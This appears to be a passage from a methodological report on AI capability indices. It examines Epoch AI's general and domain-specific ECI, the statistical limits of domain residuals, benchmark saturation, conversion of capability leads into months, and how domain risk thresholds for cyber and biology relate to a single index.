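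The agentic comparison has a similar gap. The Committee of Domain Experts has three results, none from a long agentic task: a 35% score on FrontierMath and two figures of 79.6% from PRBench, which covers finance and law. The PRBench figures are rates of agreement between experts, not test scores. Some other groups rely on a single person. The Skilled Generalist's 40% on MATH Level 5 comes from one computer science student who did not especially like mathematics, and the Domain Expert's 90% comes from a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist.

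### Why an axis is not a residual

An AI model can place high on the science axis without knowing more science than its general capability predicts. The Lab's statistical model, like the eight-factor analysis by Maimon and colleagues, has no general factor, so anything that makes AI models better at everything has to show up in the four abilities. A study of Chinese mathematics tests, *Full-information item bifactor model for mathematical ability assessment in Chinese compulsory education*, likewise notes that domain factors beneath a general ability mix general and domain variance unless a bifactor model separates them.

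Separating the two would require the correlations between the four abilities. Suppose the science ability explains 81% of the variance in a science test, the other three explain none, and every pair of abilities correlates at the same value $r$. One general factor can then account for the correlations, and it explains a share $r$ of each ability's variance:

| Correlation between abilities | General part of the test's variance | Science part | Not explained by the abilities |
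|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 69% | 12% | 19% |
| 0.40 | 32% | 49% | 19% |

The same science axis could therefore leave a small or a large science residual. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models*, a study of mental health questionnaires, took correlations above 0.85 as a sign that one general factor underlay all the others.

The Lab's index would need all six correlations between the four abilities, with their uncertainty, calculated across AI models only, because including the nine human groups would lower the correlation between science and puzzles. The correlations should also be calculated without the assumption that every release improves on the last, because that assumption could raise all six, especially for models with few scores. A separate calculation should compare models of the same age, because progress over time raises all four abilities together.

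Interpreting the correlations would also require the full table of loadings. If most benchmarks load on several skills at once, their scores can rise and fall together even when the four abilities are uncorrelated. The general factor would then appear in the loadings, and low correlations between the abilities would make the science residual look larger than it is.

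## What one index hides from forecasters and risk assessors

Epoch AI's domain indices allow a more direct comparison between a single domain and general capability than the four-skill index does. Epoch AI recalculates a model's capability from one domain's benchmarks and reports it on the scale of the general ECI. It has published these indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A forecaster can take the difference between a model's domain index and its general ECI, which is a residual in ECI points, and convert it into months.

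### How a single-domain index works

As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the calculation takes each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and keeps them fixed. It then finds the capability that best reproduces a model's scores on the domain's benchmarks alone. Suppose a model with a general ECI of 155 has taken two mathematics benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1:

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Expected score at 155 | Actual score | Expected score at 160 |
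|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 145 | 73% | 82% | 82% |
| B | 155 | 50% | 62% | 62% |

The model scores as the formula predicts for an ECI of 160, so its mathematics index is 160 and its residual is +5.

This residual understates how much better the model is at mathematics than at other things, because its mathematics scores also count towards its general ECI. If both sets of tests had equal weight, a model that performed at 160 in mathematics and 150 elsewhere would have a general ECI of about 155.

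Epoch AI will calculate a domain index from as few as two benchmarks. To get a 90% interval, it typically re-estimates the model's capability 10,000 times, each time with a random selection of the model's scores and slightly different benchmark parameters. In the example, both scores imply a capability of 160, so every selection would give about 160. The interval would not account for the possibility that a third mathematics benchmark gives a quite different result.

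### Why the indices can't show which domain is improving faster

Epoch AI warns against using these indices to compare long-run progress between domains, because its method makes them all rise at the general index's overall pace. Suppose the best models gain 10 points of general capability while their scores rise from 20% to 80% on a mathematics test and from 20% to 50% on a visual test. The general fit accounts for the faster improvement in mathematics by giving that test a steeper slope, about 0.28 compared with about 0.14 for the visual test. Converting the scores back into capability with those slopes therefore gives a gain of 10 points in both domains.

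The last step sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 130 and GPT-5's to 150. If Epoch AI does this separately for each domain, as its description implies, every domain index rises by exactly 20 points between June 2024 and August 2025, and neither model can have a residual. Any weakness Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in mathematics would not show in its mathematics score, which would distort comparisons with other Claude models.

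The indices can still show a sudden jump, or a family of models that goes from underperforming to overperforming in a domain. Fixing two points also doesn't determine the shape of the curve, so a change of speed within a domain remains visible. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such changes in four measures. Progress sped up on the general ECI, a separate mathematics index and METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) when reasoning models appeared. The trend was roughly two to three times as steep for reasoning models as for other models.

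The fourth measure, an index built from the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML, rose in a straight line. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's restrictions, such as five attempts per task and no outside tools, differ from what developers have recently trained for. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a speed-up would have been hard to detect. But the measures that did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers during training. A forecaster who applies the recent pace of the ECI to laboratory biology or Yoruba is assuming that the same speed-up happened there.

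### Residual size and speed of progress

Two toy data sets show why a residual's size gives no information about how fast a domain is improving. In both, general ability rises by one unit at each date. The first has one model at each date, and the second has two with the same general ability.

| Date | General ability | Domain ability in set 1 | Domain abilities in set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 and 0 |
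| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 and 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 and 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 and 3 |

In set 1, domain ability is always half of general ability, so there is no residual, yet the domain improves at half the pace of general ability. In set 2, average domain ability rises as fast as general ability, but every model is one unit above or below its predicted value. The variance of general ability is 1.25 and the residuals add 1, so the residuals account for 1/2.25, or 44%, of the variance in domain ability.

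The domain doesn't progress independently of general ability in either set. A forecaster who knew that general ability would reach 5 at the next date could predict a domain ability of 2.5 in set 1 and an average domain ability of 5 in set 2. Similarly, in real data from twelve models on MMLU-ProX, English scores explained only about 45% of the variance in Zulu scores, but the unexplained variance doesn't show whether Zulu is catching up.

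A claim like "half the pace" also requires a common unit, and percentages on different benchmarks don't provide one. One candidate is the time a task takes a human. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate three months earlier had been eight months, and two models released in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. Similar estimates for other domains would make their rates of progress comparable, if an hour of human work is about as hard for models in one domain as in another.

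### Domains with no tests, or only easy ones

If nobody has tested models in a domain, there is no residual to measure, however unusual the models are. The general index had almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 of them and refit all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together before it could build the cyber index. An index for biology or Swahili would also need added benchmarks and a joint refit.

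Tests that almost every model passes are nearly as uninformative as missing ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with three American models. These are some of the scores (%) in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026):

| Benchmark | Domain | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
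|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| PortBench | Software | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Cybersecurity | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 looks almost level with the others in mathematics and science and far behind in software and cybersecurity. It may be relatively better at mathematics and science, or those tests may be too easy to show how far behind it is.

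Saturation also confused the debate about Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release because of its cyber skills. Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that scores on many of those benchmarks were close to the maximum and that some of the comparisons had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. When newer, harder tests were included, the released version was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

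The benchmarks in the cyber index mostly test whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding unknown weaknesses in source code, so it looked at published vulnerability records. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May, after Anthropic had given selected companies access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so the increase could reflect more searching rather than greater skill. In curl, which has been heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

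### Converting a residual into months

To convert a residual into months, a forecaster divides it by the yearly rise of the best models' ECI and multiplies by 12. Epoch AI puts this rise at about 15 points a year since April 2024, so a 5-point lead in a domain equals about four months. The answer depends on which period the pace comes from:

| Period | ECI points per year | A 5-point lead in months |
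|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 8 | 7.5 |
| After April 2024 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Reasoning models since September 2024 | 14 | 4.3 |

A December 2025 estimate in Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* puts progress at 13 to 18 points a year (90% interval), so the same lead would be worth 3.3 to 4.6 months.

Some of these residuals are small. In mathematics, formerly a weakness for Claude, Epoch AI found a gap of at most one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, equivalent to no more than about 24 days of progress. The 90% interval for Opus 4.7's general ECI runs from 154.1 to 157.7 in Epoch AI's list of models, equivalent to almost three months of progress. Some of that uncertainty affects both indices equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, but a gap of less than one point is still hard to distinguish from zero.

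The conversion from points to months also assumes steady progress, but a single release can close a 5-point gap, and a company that stops working on a domain may never close it. The months are based on progress by the world's best models, so they don't predict how long a particular developer will take to close a gap.

Residuals can change without any change in the models, because Epoch AI keeps adding benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports 13 newly tracked benchmarks, seven of which count toward the ECI. If Epoch AI added many cyber tests to the general ECI, a model that is good at cybersecurity would get a higher general score and therefore a smaller cyber residual.

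A lead over a domain's own trend is also different from a residual. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in earlier cyber results, but a model seven months ahead in everything would show the same lead. GPT-5.5's three-month lead in cybersecurity was probably specific to that domain, because its ECI of 158.7 was roughly on the general trend. A line rising 14 points a year through the record-setting models in Epoch AI's list gives about 160 for April 2026. The conclusion is tentative, because the interval for GPT-5.5's ECI spans about four months of that trend.

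CAISI estimates how far behind a model is by finding an earlier model with similar results, rather than by using a straight line. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and cyber capabilities similar to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. It was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cybersecurity. CAISI used a separate item response model for each comparison, so the two comparisons did not need a common scale.

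This two-month difference is smaller than the difference between two kinds of cyber test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that each test a specific skill, and almost seven months behind on simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it had fewer of these simulations and could not tell whether models got stuck for lack of cyber skill or of long-term planning. CAISI found that another open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind across five domains, but it was five months behind on AISI's short tasks. Both models were closer to the frontier on narrow cyber tasks than overall, but a single "cyber lag" would hide the difference between those tasks and a complete attack.

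### Whether the general factor is getting weaker

If models are becoming more specialised, a single index will explain less of each score in future. Krakauer looked for this change by running a separate principal component analysis for each of several periods, using MMLU, the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, and the programming test HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Average correlation between benchmarks | Share of variance in first component |
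|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the decline to some developers specialising in long reasoning, tools or training focused on code. An analysis of all periods together would not reveal the decline. When Krakauer added models in order of release and recalculated the first component's share each time, it stayed above 90%, because the large differences between old and new models dominate the data.

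The 64% figure is very weak evidence, because the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average even if four models had random scores on four benchmarks. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a significance test and treats the result as descriptive.

The fall from 92% to 80% is based on more models, and in both periods the first component is clearly larger than in shuffled data. But a correlation of 0.73 among seven models has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.96, so chance could explain the fall. The earlier period is also about twice as long, and a wider range of release dates alone tends to raise the first component's share of the variance.

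Krakauer also removed the first component from a set of five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, such as between knowledge and code. However, as with the VisFactor tests, removing the component itself makes correlations negative, and with five benchmarks it pushes their average towards −1/4. The individual correlations could still be informative, but one of the strongest, the residual correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond, fell from 0.92 in the earlier period to 0.13 in the later one.

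Even a real decline would mean only that residuals had grown. Models could differ more from each other while each domain, on average, kept pace with general capability, as in the second toy data set.

### A forecasting test for an independent path

A domain has its own path if its past residuals help to forecast the domain scores of later models in a way that their general capability and their developers' usual strengths do not. The test compares three forecasts of a later model's domain ability $D$:

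$$\hat D = a + bG$$

$$\hat D = a + bG + r_f$$

$$\hat D = a + bG + r_f + s\,(t-t_0)$$

Here $G$ is the model's general ability, estimated without any tests from the domain, and $a$ and $b$ describe how domain ability has depended on $G$ so far. The term $r_f$ is the average residual of the developer's earlier models. The last forecast adds a trend, where $s$ is the yearly change in residuals up to the cutoff date $t_0$ and $t$ is the new model's release date.

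General ability alone gives perfect forecasts in the first toy data set. In the second, its forecast is wrong by one unit for every model. If one developer always makes the stronger model and another the weaker, adding the past residual $r_f$ removes this error, even though the domain has no trend of its own. There would be evidence of such a trend if the forecast that includes it beat the other two on models released after the cutoff.

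The procedure in Epoch AI's study of acceleration would also work for comparing the three forecasts here. Epoch AI used it to compare curves within each measure, fitting eight kinds of curve to the models released before a cutoff and calculating the errors on later models up to 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead. It then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated the process. It chose six months as its main horizon in advance and checked whether leaving out single observations or blocks of data changed which curve was best. The same steps could compare projections for separate skills, such as those from the four-skill index, with a forecast based on general capability.

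Such a test can separate $b$ from $s$ only if it includes models whose general ability is unusual for their date, such as recent small models. GPT-5, from August 2025, has an ECI of 150.0, and Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, from July 2026, has 150.2. If newer models are consistently better at Swahili or virology than older ones with the same ECI, progress in that domain does not depend on general capability alone.

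Such a comparison would have to control for model size, because a small new model may store fewer facts than an older flagship with the same ECI. It should also use at least two tests of the domain.

### Risk thresholds for separate domains

AI companies already make their most important safety decisions by domain. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has separate thresholds for domains such as chemical and biological weapons. AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, but says that this estimate doesn't support inferences about other capabilities.

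A risk threshold depends on how much a model can do, not on how that compares with what its general capability predicts. If a model is 5 ECI points weaker in virology than expected, and virology otherwise keeps pace with general capability, its successors will reach a given level of virology skill about four months later than they would without that gap. A negative residual may therefore delay a risk without removing it, and a positive one leaves less time to prepare. An assessor needs both the general trend and the domain's residual to estimate when models will cross the threshold.

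Even a good domain index measures only part of the risk. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, models that did well on biology benchmarks gave novices no clear advantage. Similarly, network defences or a model's safeguards can weaken the link between cyber scores and real attacks.

A general index can still help with safety work when risk thresholds are set by domain. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of third-party notes on the method, Anthropic used its own version of the index in its evaluation of Mythos Preview under the Responsible Scaling Policy. That version combines public and internal benchmarks. A company can use such an index to notice that overall progress has sped up, and then decide which domains to test sooner.

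### The case for a single index

The practical advantage of one index is that it covers more models and a longer period than individual benchmarks. Those benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so few can measure progress for longer. The ECI can compare old and new models that share no benchmarks, provided each has at least four scores. No comparable domain score exists for most models and most domains.

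A general index also has less random error because it averages more tests. If each benchmark measures a model's capability with an error of 6 ECI points, an average of two benchmarks has an error of about 4.2 points, equivalent to 3.4 months of progress at the recent pace. An average of 16 has an error of 1.5 points, or 1.2 months. With only two domain tests, many apparent leads and lags of a few months would be noise. Developers can also choose which results to publish, and a favourable choice affects an index of two benchmarks more than an index of 16.

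The general index also predicts many individual benchmarks well. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and the benchmarks it analysed, though this is partly circular because those benchmarks are inputs to the ECI. The lowest correlation was 0.46, so the index was a poor guide to how models rank on at least one benchmark.

An assessor can combine the general index with domain test results by starting from the general prediction and adding only the part of the domain residual that is likely to recur on new tests. If that part is 60% of the residual variance, a measured lead of 5 ECI points becomes an estimated lead of 3 points, or about 2.4 months instead of 4. With a single unreliable test, the estimate stays close to the general prediction. It moves towards the domain result as more tests of the domain give similar results. For a domain without any tests, the assessor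 has only the general prediction, and its uncertainty should include the spread of residuals across tested domains.
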